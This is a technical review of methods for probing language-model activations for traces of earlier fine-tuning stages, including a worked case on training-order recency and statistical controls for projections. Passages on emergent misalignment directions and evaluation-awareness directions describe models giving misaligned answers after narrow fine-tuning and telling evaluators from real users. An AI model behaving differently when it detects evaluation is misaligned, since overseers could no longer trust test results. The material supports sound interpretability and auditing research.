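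That conclusion is plausible, but the study reports no score for a frozen probe, and the cosine alone doesn't determine one. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, and their means lie D standard deviations apart. A direction with cosine c to the best one then gives an accuracy of Φ(cD/2), if the cut-off is recentred. With c = 0.45 and D = 4, refitting gives 98% and the old direction 82%. With D = 8, the old direction still gives 96%. Different directions can also separate easy classes within one checkpoint. In Nabi's base model, the probe's direction and the difference of means had an average similarity of 0.85, so a similarity below 1 between checkpoints needn't mean that the representation changed.

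Maruyama and Pace found that frozen directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but worked less well after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both periods. A direction from the untrained network also scored well on late checkpoints, although it could not reflect anything the network had learned. A frozen direction's success on later checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that it meant the same thing earlier.

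Leask and Al Moubayed report that in some cases a base model's probe does badly on a fine-tuned version partly because of affine changes to the activation space, such as rotations, stretches and shifts. They rewrite the probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 of the model's activations, which makes the probe insensitive to these changes.

### Flat profiles at three heights

A flat profile is a curve that stays level over layers, checkpoints or stages. What it means depends on its height.

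A curve that stays at chance suggests that the label isn't linearly readable, but using the wrong token position or too little data would produce the same curve. As with projections, testing the A-only model helps to tell whether B removed or moved the information, or whether the probe could never have detected it. A small test set can also hide a weak effect. With 400 test towns, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a true accuracy of 53% would be hard to distinguish from chance. If scores agree to the last digit across checkpoints, the software usually loaded the same weights each time.

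A curve that is level at the ceiling shows that the task has become too easy to register further change. Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, 1,000 training steps apart, with 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy over the 16 layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. Harder test sentences can lower the ceiling, but they change what the curve measures, as four probes on these checkpoints demonstrate:

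| What the probe distinguishes | Accuracy from words alone | First step with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word from a neutral one | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| A positive adjective from a negative one | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| A moral act from an immoral one, by context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| A grammatical sentence from a faulty one | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

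The curves rise earlier for concepts whose sentences are easier to separate by their words alone, so the order of the curves is not enough to establish the order in which the model learned the concepts.

A curve that is already high at the first layer suggests a word-level cue, because the network has done little processing by then. Nabi's difference-of-means directions started at an AUROC of 0.992 in the first layer. A classifier based only on the words in the prompts scored 0.991, so this separation required little processing by the model. Prompt length was also a cue in the first version of the dataset, where it alone gave an AUROC of 0.994. Matching the lengths reduced this to 0.66.

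The same warning applies to the start of a curve over checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace found an AUROC of about 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. After they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores for some categories of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. In the revised post, they conclude that some surface cue must have remained after the rewriting, because an untrained network can't have captured either concept. They had originally suggested that these two concepts might be easier for the model to capture. Early scores came close to chance only on test sets whose harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones.

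### Comparisons that should stay level

A flat-profile control is a comparison that the stage cannot affect, so its accuracy curve should stay level. The name is not standard, but such controls are common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one when they ran their probe on a model without fine-tuning. In the running example, the developer could invent a third set of a thousand towns, leave them out of all training, and divide them at random into two groups. A probe for group membership should stay at 50% accuracy at every layer and checkpoint. If its accuracy rises, the split or the prompts leak information about group membership.

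The skipped-stage model is not a suitable control for this label. It has trained on B's towns but not on A's, so a probe could separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

Some controls should keep a high, steady accuracy. A probe for whether a question is in English or French should work equally well before and after B. If its accuracy drops at the same checkpoint as that of the probe for A, the likely cause is a general change in the activations or a fault in the extraction rather than the loss of a trace. For projections, two skipped-stage runs with different seeds serve as a control, since the difference between their curves shows how much variation to expect without any effect of A.

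### Critical noise, for when accuracy is at the ceiling

Reblitz-Richardson proposes a second measurement, critical noise, for accuracy curves that have stopped changing. The procedure adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test activations, with σ set to 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A layer's critical noise is the smallest of these values at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%, or 10 if accuracy never falls that low. A low value means the representation is fragile.

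Let m be an example's distance from the probe's decision boundary, positive on the correct side. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added, the probe classifies the example correctly with probability Φ(m/σ). If all examples had the same m, accuracy would fall to 60% when the noise was about four times that distance (m/σ = 0.25). Critical noise can therefore distinguish a wide separation from a narrow one even when both give 95% accuracy without noise.

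The main experiment started from the OLMo 2 checkpoint at step 1,000 and fine-tuned it separately on three texts:

| Fine-tuning text | Peak probe accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 | 6 |
| Moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" | 0.750 | 5.63 | 10 |
| Darwin, as a non-moral control | 0.750 | 6.94 | 7 |

The accuracies are nearly the same, but the model trained on repeated moral statements tolerates less noise. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the model memorising the sentence patterns, which left only narrow separations at many layers.

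However, critical noise is seriously confounded by the scale of the activations, as the study itself notes. Doubling every activation doubles m, and so doubles critical noise, without making the classes any easier to tell apart. In OLMo 2 1B, the typical size of an entry grows from 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. Noise of 1 is then nearly eight times the size of an early entry but equal to a late one, so late layers look robust whatever they represent. At step 36,000, critical noise was 7.1 times as high in late layers as in early ones, but only about twice as high after rescaling every layer to the same size. Rescaling also removed most of the change in critical noise that appeared after accuracy levelled off. On a longer list of noise levels, the raw average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, whereas the rescaled average rose from 13.8 to 15.0.

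The fine-tuning result is weaker but still present after rescaling. The study's main text treats the three models as equal in scale, but a later addendum reports that activations in the model trained on moral statements were about 10% smaller on average. The addendum also replaces the coarse list of noise levels with an exact calculation, because the list exaggerates small differences. A layer that fails at 2.9 gets the value 3, while one that fails at 3.1 gets 10. The rescaled values, which are the ones to cite, are 1.37 for the moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The difference between the moral statements and the fables is 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

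That interval barely excludes zero, and it can't account for variation between training runs, because there was only one model per text. The texts also differed in length, from 247,000 to 500,000 tokens. Reblitz-Richardson adds that critical noise doesn't distinguish the width of a separation from its redundancy (how many directions carry it), and that all the results come from OLMo models and English text. Since no training stage followed the fine-tuning, the experiment doesn't test whether such a difference lasts. A study of traces could still use the measurement at a fixed layer, with rescaled activations and several training runs for each model.

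## A worked case: telling early from late fine-tuning data

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, Krasheninnikov and colleagues provided the main evidence that activations reveal which fine-tuning stage a name came from. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, on six datasets in turn. An earlier workshop paper, *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, mainly used two.

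### Six datasets that differ only in their names

The data describes 16,000 famous people from a historical database. Each person has four question-and-answer pairs about facts such as birth date, occupation or nationality, which makes 64,000 pairs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced every name with a random three-token alias, so Cleopatra might become "xyzab" in every question about her. They divided the people into six groups of about 2,670 and trained on one group at a time, making five passes (epochs) through its questions. Each stage took about 417 training steps of 128 examples. A second version of the data is less artificial, with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and sentences that follow more than 17,000 patterns.

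They kept the learning rate constant, which removes a problem that affects studies of ordinary pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the model learns from late data at a low rate. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* notes that the final OLMo 2 checkpoint gives no way to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the learning rate.

The test prompts used a question template that never appeared in fine-tuning, such as "What does xyzab mean?", with no answer attached. For any two stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression probe at every layer and token position, using 80% of the aliases for training and the other 20% for testing, over five random splits. The held-out aliases were excluded only from the probe's training, since the language model had trained on all of them. The tokens before the alias are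 the same in every prompt, so they serve as a flat-profile control, and probes on those tokens detected no signal.

### Centroids and the recency axis

A centroid is the average activation over all the names from one stage, at a fixed layer and token. Six stages give six centroids, c₁ to c₆. The recency axis is the average difference between the last and the first:

r = average of (c₆ − c₁), and the position of stage i is cᵢ · r / ‖r‖

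The average covers eight differences, from two training runs with four test questions each. The sign is arbitrary, and we chose the one that gives recent stages higher scores. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plotted centroids from four training runs, using layer 13 at the last prompt token. In every run, the six centroids lay in training order on a nearly straight line, with wider gaps between the recent stages.

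An axis computed from stages 1 and 6 will place those two at opposite ends, so the evidence comes from the four middle stages and from the two runs that did not contribute to the axis. If the centroids differed only by noise, the four middle stages would fall in the right order one time in 24, and all six stages of a run that did not contribute to the axis would do so one time in 720. An axis computed from stages 5 and 6 also put the four earlier stages in order, although axes from stages 1 and 2 or from 2 and 3 put a few neighbouring stages in the wrong order.

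The effect is small compared with the other variation in the activations. The six centroids lie on a slight curve in the plane that best fits them, but that plane contains only 1.13% of the variance of the activations. In a model trained in two stages, the groups overlapped completely in a plot of the two largest principal components, so an investigator who looked only at such plots would miss the signal.

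The lines from the four runs were roughly parallel, even though each run had its own aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, because a direction created by fine-tuning would probably differ between runs. The probe directions were less closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 at the last token in layer 9 between two runs with different aliases and test questions. Random directions in this model's 2,048-entry residual stream typically have cosine similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the two probes are much more similar than chance would explain, but they are not interchangeable.

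### How well probes separate the stages

A probe has to place individual names, which is harder than ordering averages over thousands of them. These are the mean accuracies for every pair of stages, at the last token in layer 13:

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| Stage 2 | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Stage 3 | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
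| Stage 4 | | | | 62% | 78% |
| Stage 5 | | | | | 62% |

The low accuracies for neighbouring stages probably understate how far apart those stages are. Under the Gaussian formula used earlier, an accuracy of Φ(D/2) corresponds to a distance of D standard deviations. The 91% accuracy between stages 1 and 6 then gives a distance of 2.7, while the distances between neighbouring stages add up to only 1.7. A path through intermediate points can't be shorter than the direct one, so the probes for neighbouring stages must have missed some of the separation. This is probably because each probe had 2,048 weights fitted to about 4,270 names, and estimation errors reduce accuracy more when the true difference is small.

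The amount of training between two datasets also seems to matter more than the number of stage boundaries. The workshop paper reported 90% accuracy for a model trained in only two stages. Each of those stages had 8,000 names, so it lasted about 1,250 steps, three times as long as a stage in the six-stage model. Stages three apart in the six-stage model are separated by the same number of steps, and probes told them apart with 71% to 85% accuracy. The two-stage probes also had three times as many names to learn from, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

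The result holds in other models and training setups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the six stages on Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the probes reached about 85% for stage 1 against stage 6. They trained the same matrices in all six stages, so later stages could overwrite earlier ones. The pairwise pattern also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the small Llama model, the more natural aliases lowered the accuracy for stage 1 against stage 6 to about 80%. Training that model once on 20 different sentences per name instead of five times on four sentences made no difference, so the signal doesn't depend on repetition.

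### What moves a stage along the axis

Training order could affect the activations through several properties of the data, such as how recently or how much the model trained on it. Four experiments help separate these properties.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each stage and projected names from all six datasets, including those not yet used in training, onto the recency axis. Unseen names lay at one end and names from the latest stage at the other. But from stage 4 onwards, names from stage 1 were indistinguishable from unseen names on this axis. A second axis, based on the difference between unseen names and names from stage 1, separated seen from unseen names and also put the stages in order. A low score on the recency axis alone can therefore mean that a name was seen early in training or never seen.

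They also trained the finished model again on one of the six datasets, as a seventh stage, and that dataset moved to the recent end of the axis. In another experiment, training one stage for 15 epochs instead of 5 pushed its centroid further towards the recent end.

Finally, they trained the six-stage model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. This training treats all the names alike, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping them apart. The centroids moved closer together but stayed in their original order. The probes' accuracy at telling stage 1 from stage 6 fell from over 90% to about 63%, and from about 80% to 60% with the natural aliases. They refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so a rotation of the direction alone can't explain the fall.

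No simple reading of the axis accounts for all of these results:

| What the axis might track | Order of the six stages | Repeated stage moves to the recent end | 15 epochs push a stage further | Order survives mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Latest exposure | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| Average time of exposure | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits only in part |
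| Total amount of training | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| How well the model now retains the names | Fits if older names fade | Fits | Fits | Fits only if differences outlast 30 equal epochs |

Training on a stage for 15 epochs instead of 5 doesn't make its names more recent, because no less training follows it, and mixed training makes all the names equally recent. Latest exposure therefore would not explain an effect of stage length or a difference between names after mixed training, although it is the obvious candidate and Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the axis in terms of recency.

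They consider average time of exposure more plausible, with reservations. A simple average does not fit the result for the repeated stage. If time is measured in stage lengths, stage 1 is centred on 0.5 and a seventh stage on 6.5, so repeating stage 1 as the seventh stage would give it an average of 3.5, the same as stage 4. Yet repeated stages moved all the way to the recent end. Under mixed training, the gap in average time between stages 1 and 6 would shrink from 5 stage lengths to 2.3 after 6 epochs and 0.7 after 30, but probe accuracy hardly changed after the first few epochs.

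The best remaining candidate explanation is how well the model retains the names, because models do forget older material more. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured the effect of inserting a document at different points in training. At most 21% of the peak effect survived to the end for the earliest insertions and 82% for the latest. But this explanation assumes that differences in retention persist through 30 epochs of equal training. It also doesn't explain why repeating stage 2 reversed the order of some of the later stages.

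### Balancing confidence and other statistics

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also shuffled the probe's labels as a third control. Accuracy was 50%, as it was for the model without fine-tuning and the model trained on mixed data from the start.

But the three controls can't rule out that the model is simply more confident about recent names, since that difference would be missing from the controls too. The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that a linear map from Llama-3.2-1B's activation at a token can estimate how high a score the model had given that token beforehand. In most layers of the model's second half, the map explained over 60% of the variance. If the model predicts recently learned aliases better, the probes could be picking up prediction accuracy. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for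 LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) tested finished models on their own training batches and found that how well a model retains data depends on when it trained on that data.

To test such explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced 13 statistics in a two-stage model. Six describe the activation: its length, its largest entry, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its entries. The other seven describe the model's scores for the next token (logits), including their maximum and the entropy of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty.

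Suppose we balance the two stages on one statistic, activation length. Of 100 names, 30 from stage 1 and 10 from stage 2 have short activations, while 20 from stage 1 and 40 from stage 2 have long ones. Balancing keeps 10 names from each stage in the short bin and 20 from each in the long bin. The 60 names kept have the same mix of lengths in both stages, so a probe trained on them gains little from length. Training a second probe on 60 names drawn at random from the original 100 shows how much accuracy falls just because there is less data.

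Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied this balancing to all combinations of the six activation statistics at once, then separately to all combinations of the seven logit statistics. Balancing the activation statistics lowered accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the logit statistics did so at two of those positions, with a larger effect.

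Activation length explains some, but not all, of the probes' accuracy. At the last token, the average length was 15.43 for stage 1 and 16.14 for stage 2, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Length alone would classify about 62% of names correctly. At the question mark, the average length was 11.31 for both stages, yet the probes still reached about 70% accuracy.

The number of bins also limits the balancing experiment. With 5 bins per statistic, 3,958 training names remained at the last token, but values within such wide bins can still differ. With 20 bins, 1,469 names remained. With 65 bins, only 14 remained, which is far too few to train a probe on, so similar scores for balanced and random data mean little in that case.

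They also balanced statistics that span several tokens. Balancing those that describe the model's earlier predictions had almost no effect at most positions. This is the closest test of the prediction-accuracy explanation, but the plotted results come from balancing the uncertainty of those predictions and the probability of the model's top choice, not the score it gave to the token that followed. They then had the model continue each prompt 20 times and balanced measures of how uncertain and varied the continuations were, which lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence therefore seems to account for part of the signal but is unlikely to account for all of it, though a combination of statistics from different groups could explain more than any one group does.

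### The sampling error of the 63% figure

The accuracy after mixed training is the number that most needs an error estimate, because it is much closer to chance than the original 91%. One fifth of each stage's names is about 530, so a test on two stages uses about 1,067 names. The standard error is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,067) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 60% to 66%. Averaging over five splits makes the true sampling error somewhat smaller. Chance is more than eight standard errors away, so the luck of which names ended up in the test set can't explain the result.

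This interval applies to a single fine-tuned model and doesn't include variation between runs. Another run with new aliases and a different order of examples could retain a stronger or weaker signal, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues give no spread over runs for this experiment. The natural-alias model ended at about 60%, which is encouraging, but it came from a different run and was also trained on different data.

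The 63% is also the highest of the 12 scores in the plot, which covers four layers and three token positions. Choosing the best of 12 adds at most about 2.4 points on average, which could raise a true 50% to about 52% but not to 63%. The choice of layer and position may affect the headline figure too, since the pairwise results give 91% for stages 1 and 6, while a summary by Krasheninnikov and colleagues gives "up to 95%".

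### Individual questions and reported stages

In the experiments so far, all the questions about a person belonged to the same stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a two-stage model in which every person appeared in both stages, but with different questions. One stage might contain a question about a person's birth and the other a question about their occupation. The researchers then probed the model's activations on the exact training questions.

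Accuracy was only about 60%, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. The strong signal in the main experiment therefore depends on when the model trained on a name, and the model keeps much less information about when it trained on a particular question. In the running example, a probe for origin should work much better if each invented town appears in only one dataset. If A and B contained different questions about the same towns, a negative result would be only weak evidence that A had left no other traces.

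With extra training, the model itself can also identify when a name appeared in its fine-tuning data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a two-stage model to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On 3,200 names held out from this extra training, it was right 79.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.7 points. That is about 10 points below the 90% the workshop paper reported for probes on a two-stage model. Like fitting a probe, the extra training used thousands of labelled examples.

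### An unexplained mechanism

Unsurprisingly, training order changes the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Dataset A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and dataset B has the loss (3/2)θ², which is lowest at 0. A step on A moves the weight to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it back to 0.07. In the reverse order, the step on B changes nothing and the step on A moves the weight to 0.1, so the final weight is 0.1 instead of 0.07.

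Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, uses a general version of this calculation. For one small step on each dataset, the two orders give weights that differ by approximately

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of a dataset's loss at the starting weights, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. In the example, this gives 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 0) = −0.03, the exact difference. Sweeney trained pairs of models in opposite orders and projected the difference between their weights onto the predicted direction. This identified which model came from which order in 92% of cases across four language models, where chance is 50%, though the projection shrank with further training. The method needs both models and both datasets. It explains why order affects the weights at all, but not why names from different stages end up in order along one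 direction in the activations.

It is also unclear why the signal outlasts mixed training, though results from much smaller networks give some support to Krasheninnikov and colleagues' suggestion that training leaves harmless distinctions in place. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes identical recurrent networks that were first trained on either task A or task B, then all trained on task C until their outputs matched. A classifier could still identify the first task from quantities computed from the weights. When a little noise was added, it could do so only from quantities that had no effect on the loss.

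The models in the training-order study have at most 8 billion parameters, and the data consists of short, similar sentences about people with invented names. Real fine-tuning stages differ in topic, style and objective, which would give a probe many other cues and might erase more of the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same ordering would arise in a model trained from scratch. They suggest that an axis found by fine-tuning might reveal the order of a model's pretraining data, but they have not tested this.

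## Measuring a shift along a direction against random directions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the recency axis from the stages they wanted to put in order. To test whether a behaviour such as flattery has left a trace, an investigator must first choose a direction for the behaviour, then measure how far the finished model's activations have moved along it. This can mislead because the direction may represent something other than the behaviour, or because a movement that looks large may be no larger than the movement along random directions.

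### Ways to construct a direction

The simplest way to compute a flattery direction is to subtract the mean activation for plain answers from the mean activation for flattering ones. This isolates flattery only if the two groups differ in no other way. If the flattering answers are also longer or more cheerful, length and cheerfulness become part of the direction.

Contrasting prompts reduce this problem because the two texts in a pair differ in only a few words. The direction in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* comes from 16 such pairs, in which one prompt has wording like "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If h(x⁺) and h(x⁻) are the activations at the last token of the two prompts, then

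v = (1/16) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)] and u = v / ‖v‖

Topic and length largely cancel within a pair. The construction assumes that a prompt announcing an evaluator changes the activations in the same way as a test question that announces nothing. This assumption held only partly. Projections onto u distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. At several layers, mostly in the Olmo models, the ranking was reversed.

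Persona vectors are directions of this kind for character traits. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe them as directions that organise a model's dispositions, so that it can take on a persona to suit the context. They connect these vectors with emergent misalignment, which they describe as a shift into a broadly "evil" persona. Using a direction built from prompts to look for a trace of training also assumes that a trait lies along the same direction whether a prompt or training produced it. The A-only model tests this assumption. If the model flatters constantly but its projection has not risen, the direction is wrong for this study.

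The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a direction, but they are chosen to separate the classes and can differ greatly from the difference of means, which shows how the average activation moved. For two Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix Σ and a difference of means δ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, so it gives less weight to axes along which activations vary a lot within each class. Suppose δ = (3, 0.5), and the variances along the two axes are 9 and 0.25. The difference of means points almost entirely along the first axis, but the probe's weights are (3/9, 0.5/0.25) = (0.33, 2), which point almost entirely along the second. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.32. The probe classifies 76% of examples correctly, compared with 70% for the difference of means.

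Standardising the activations before fitting a probe is good practice for classification, but it gives entries that hardly vary a large influence on the direction, because converting the weights back to the original activations means dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its entry. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked for this problem by comparing the variance of the activations along each probe direction with the variance along random ones. Most probe directions had tens of times as much variance. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang had fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the probe direction had no more variance than a random one. Jiang treats ratios below 3 as too low for an experiment that deletes the direction. The same check is worth running before interpreting a projection.

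### A misalignment direction shared by several fine-tunes

Work on emergent misalignment is good evidence that a direction from one fine-tuned model can represent the same thing in another. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using rank-32 LoRA matrices throughout the network, until it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.8% of the time. They averaged the residual stream over all answer tokens, separately for misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference between the two averages at each of the 48 layers. Adding one of these directions to the original chat model anywhere from layer 12 to layer 31 made it misaligned too, and in the middle layers up to half its answers were misaligned.

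The test that matters most for comparing models was a transfer. The researchers trained a much smaller set of additions on the same medical data, just nine rank-1 matrices, and computed a single direction from that model. They then removed it from the activations of a different model, which had learned from advice on extreme sports and had 336 larger matrices:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, compared with a fall from 11.25% to 1% in the model that supplied the direction. The direction therefore carries over to a model with a different dataset and a different number of trainable parameters, although all the models were fine-tuned from the same base model and none was trained further afterwards.

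A single rank-1 matrix can cause emergent misalignment by adding multiples of one learned vector to the residual stream. That vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer. The residual stream of this model has 5,120 entries, so random directions would typically give a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, and 0.04 is unlikely to be pure chance. Still, each direction accounts for less than 0.2% of the other's squared length. When the researchers added each vector separately, the resulting changes at later layers had a similarity of 0.42. Two fine-tunes can thus push a model in nearly perpendicular directions at one layer and produce similar changes at later ones, so a projection at a single layer could miss one of them completely.

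A direction's label also doesn't establish what the direction represents. The same researchers built separate directions for sexist, medical and financial misalignment by selecting answers on those subjects. Each direction's similarity to the general misalignment direction was between 0.65 and 0.95, and the researchers warn against concluding that the model has a "sexism" vector. A higher projection onto a flattery direction could likewise reflect a general tendency to please.

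### Keeping the direction out of the test

A direction computed from the models under test gives a positive result whether or not the earlier fine-tuning left a trace. Let δ be the average difference in activations between the finished model and the skipped-stage model. If the investigator scales δ to length one and projects the difference onto it, the projection is ‖δ‖, which is never negative and practically never zero.

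Measuring the shift on the same prompts used to compute the direction causes a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts come from one source, and their activations lie about 10 units from their average. The averages of the two sets will differ by about √(2 × 10²/100) = 1.4 units by chance. The sets will therefore appear about 1.4 units apart when projected onto the direction of that difference. On fresh prompts from the same source, the gap along that direction would average zero.

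Contamination can also hide a trace. If the same A-only model supplies both the direction and the estimate of how far A first moved the activations, that estimate will be too large, because the direction is fitted partly to chance features of that training run. The shift that remains in the finished model then looks too small by comparison. The direction can instead come from a second A-only run with a different seed, or from contrasting prompts in the base model, which was trained on neither dataset.

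### Projection, cosine and the share that remains

For a shift δ and a unit direction u, the projection is

δ·u = ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. A shift of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.8 has a projection of 0.4, and so does a shift of length 4 with a cosine of 0.1. In the first case the model has moved only a little, nearly all of it along u. In the second the model has moved a long way, mostly elsewhere, and u accounts for 1% of the squared length. Projection is the right measure for how much of a behaviour's direction is present, cosine for how specific the movement is to that direction, and a study of traces needs both.

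The cosine should be taken between the shift and the flattery direction, not between the two checkpoints' activations. Activations from two checkpoints of one model usually share a large component, so their cosine similarity can be close to 1 even if they differ only along the flattery direction.

The share of A's original effect that remains, 40% in the earlier four-model example, is

R = (p_AB − p_B) / (p_A − p_0)

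Here p is the mean projection of a model's activations onto u over the same prompts, and the subscripts stand for training on A then B, on B only, on A only, and on neither. R is a way of arranging the comparison, not a published index. Suppose that at one layer the four values are 0.9, 0.5, 2.2 and 0.2, respectively. Training on A alone raised the projection by 2.0, and the model trained on A then B is still 0.4 above the B-only model, so R is 0.4/2.0, or 20%. An investigator without a B-only model would have to use the base model's 0.2 as the baseline instead, which gives 0.7/2.0, or 35%. The extra 15 points come from B, which raised the projection by 0.3 on its own.

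The uncertainty in R comes from all four values. If each has a standard error of 0.1 over training runs, the standard error of R in this example is about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 6% to 34%. R is unreliable when its denominator is small. If A had raised the projection by only 0.2 at first, the same errors would make R meaningless, and it would be better to report the difference p_AB − p_B by itself. R can also exceed 100% if stage B amplifies an effect of A, or be negative if stage B overshoots in correcting it.

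A general change in the size of activations also affects R. If B shrinks every activation by 10%, the numerator shrinks by 10%, even if nothing specific to A is lost. Dividing each projection by the standard deviation of the activations along u in the same model removes this effect.

### How far random directions reach

Is a projection of 0.5 large? One answer comes from projecting the same shift onto random directions. Let u be a random vector of length one in d dimensions, with every orientation equally likely, and let v be a fixed vector of length one. Rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis. The cosine between the two is then simply u₁, the first entry of u. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The average of u₁ itself is zero, because u and −u are equally likely. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

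1/√d

The cosine similarity between a fixed shift and a random direction in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, at d = 4,096. If the shift has length 4, its projections onto random directions have a standard deviation of 4/64, or about 0.06, so a projection of 0.5 is eight standard deviations from the mean of zero.

Testing many directions only slightly increases the largest projection expected by chance. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) prove a theorem about random changes to a model's weights, and the same arithmetic applies here. The largest of N random projections onto a fixed vector grows very slowly, in proportion to √(2 ln N). Among 1,000 random directions, the largest projection would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.20 in this example.

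This standard, by which 0.5 is overwhelming evidence, is often far too lenient because it treats all orientations as equally likely. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, as Jiang's ratios show. Directions built from real activations tend to lean towards the high-variance axes, and so do the shifts that fine-tuning causes. Two vectors that lean towards the same few axes will have a sizeable cosine even if one has to do with flattery and the other with recipes.

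To see how much this matters, suppose that 3 of the 4 units of the shift lie along one axis, that this axis holds 30% of the variance of the activations, and that the other 70% is spread thinly over thousands of axes. Draw a random vector with the same covariance as the activations and scale it to length one. Its component along the dominant axis is

√0.3 z / √(0.7 + 0.3z²)

where z is a standard normal number. The median size of this component is 0.40, so the median projection of the shift is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, ignoring the sign. Nearly 60% of such directions give more than 1, and about 80% give more than the 0.5 that looked so impressive.

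An investigator can draw these directions without computing a covariance matrix by subtracting the average activation from each recorded activation, multiplying each difference by its own random normal number, adding the products and scaling the sum to length one. The activations should come from the skipped-stage model, so that the effect of A doesn't enter the control.

### Stricter controls

| Control | How to draw the directions | What a result beyond it rules out |
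|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | All orientations equally likely | Chance alignment in a space without preferred axes |
| Covariance-matched | Random vectors with the covariance of the activations | A shift along axes on which activations vary a lot anyway |
| Variance-matched ("energy-matched") | Random directions along which activations vary as much as along u | An effect of the amount of variance along u |
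| Shuffled-label | Same texts and procedure as for u, with the labels mixed up | An effect of the texts or the procedure rather than the contrast |
| Irrelevant fine-tunes | Directions of the shifts that unrelated training causes | Movement that nearly any fine-tune would produce |

The controls are listed roughly in order of increasing strictness, with exceptions. If the activations vary very little along u, a movement of 0.5 could be many standard deviations, yet covariance-matched directions would easily exceed it because most of them lean towards the high-variance axes. The variance-matched control suits such a case better. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20% of that along the probe's direction. Deleting the probe's direction from small models that tracked the nesting depth of brackets lowered one model's accuracy by almost a third. Deleting a variance-matched direction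 never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4% in any of 32 combinations of task and model, so the amount of variance deleted does not explain the damage. Jiang's experiment measured damage to a task, not a shift between models, but the same directions would serve as controls for a projection.

When activations vary far more along u than along a typical direction, mixing the leading principal components in random proportions gives candidate directions with enough variance. Drawing isotropic directions and keeping the suitable ones won't work, because almost none would qualify.

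For a difference of means, shuffling the labels is nearly equivalent to matching the covariance. If the labels carry no information, the difference between the two group averages is a random vector with the covariance of the activations, up to a scale factor. Shuffling has the advantage of preserving everything else about the construction, including a small or unbalanced sample. With paired prompts, shuffling means swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs. Sixteen pairs allow 32,768 different directions, not counting reversals. Each still contains some of the true contrast, typically about a quarter of its length, so the control is, if anything, too strict.

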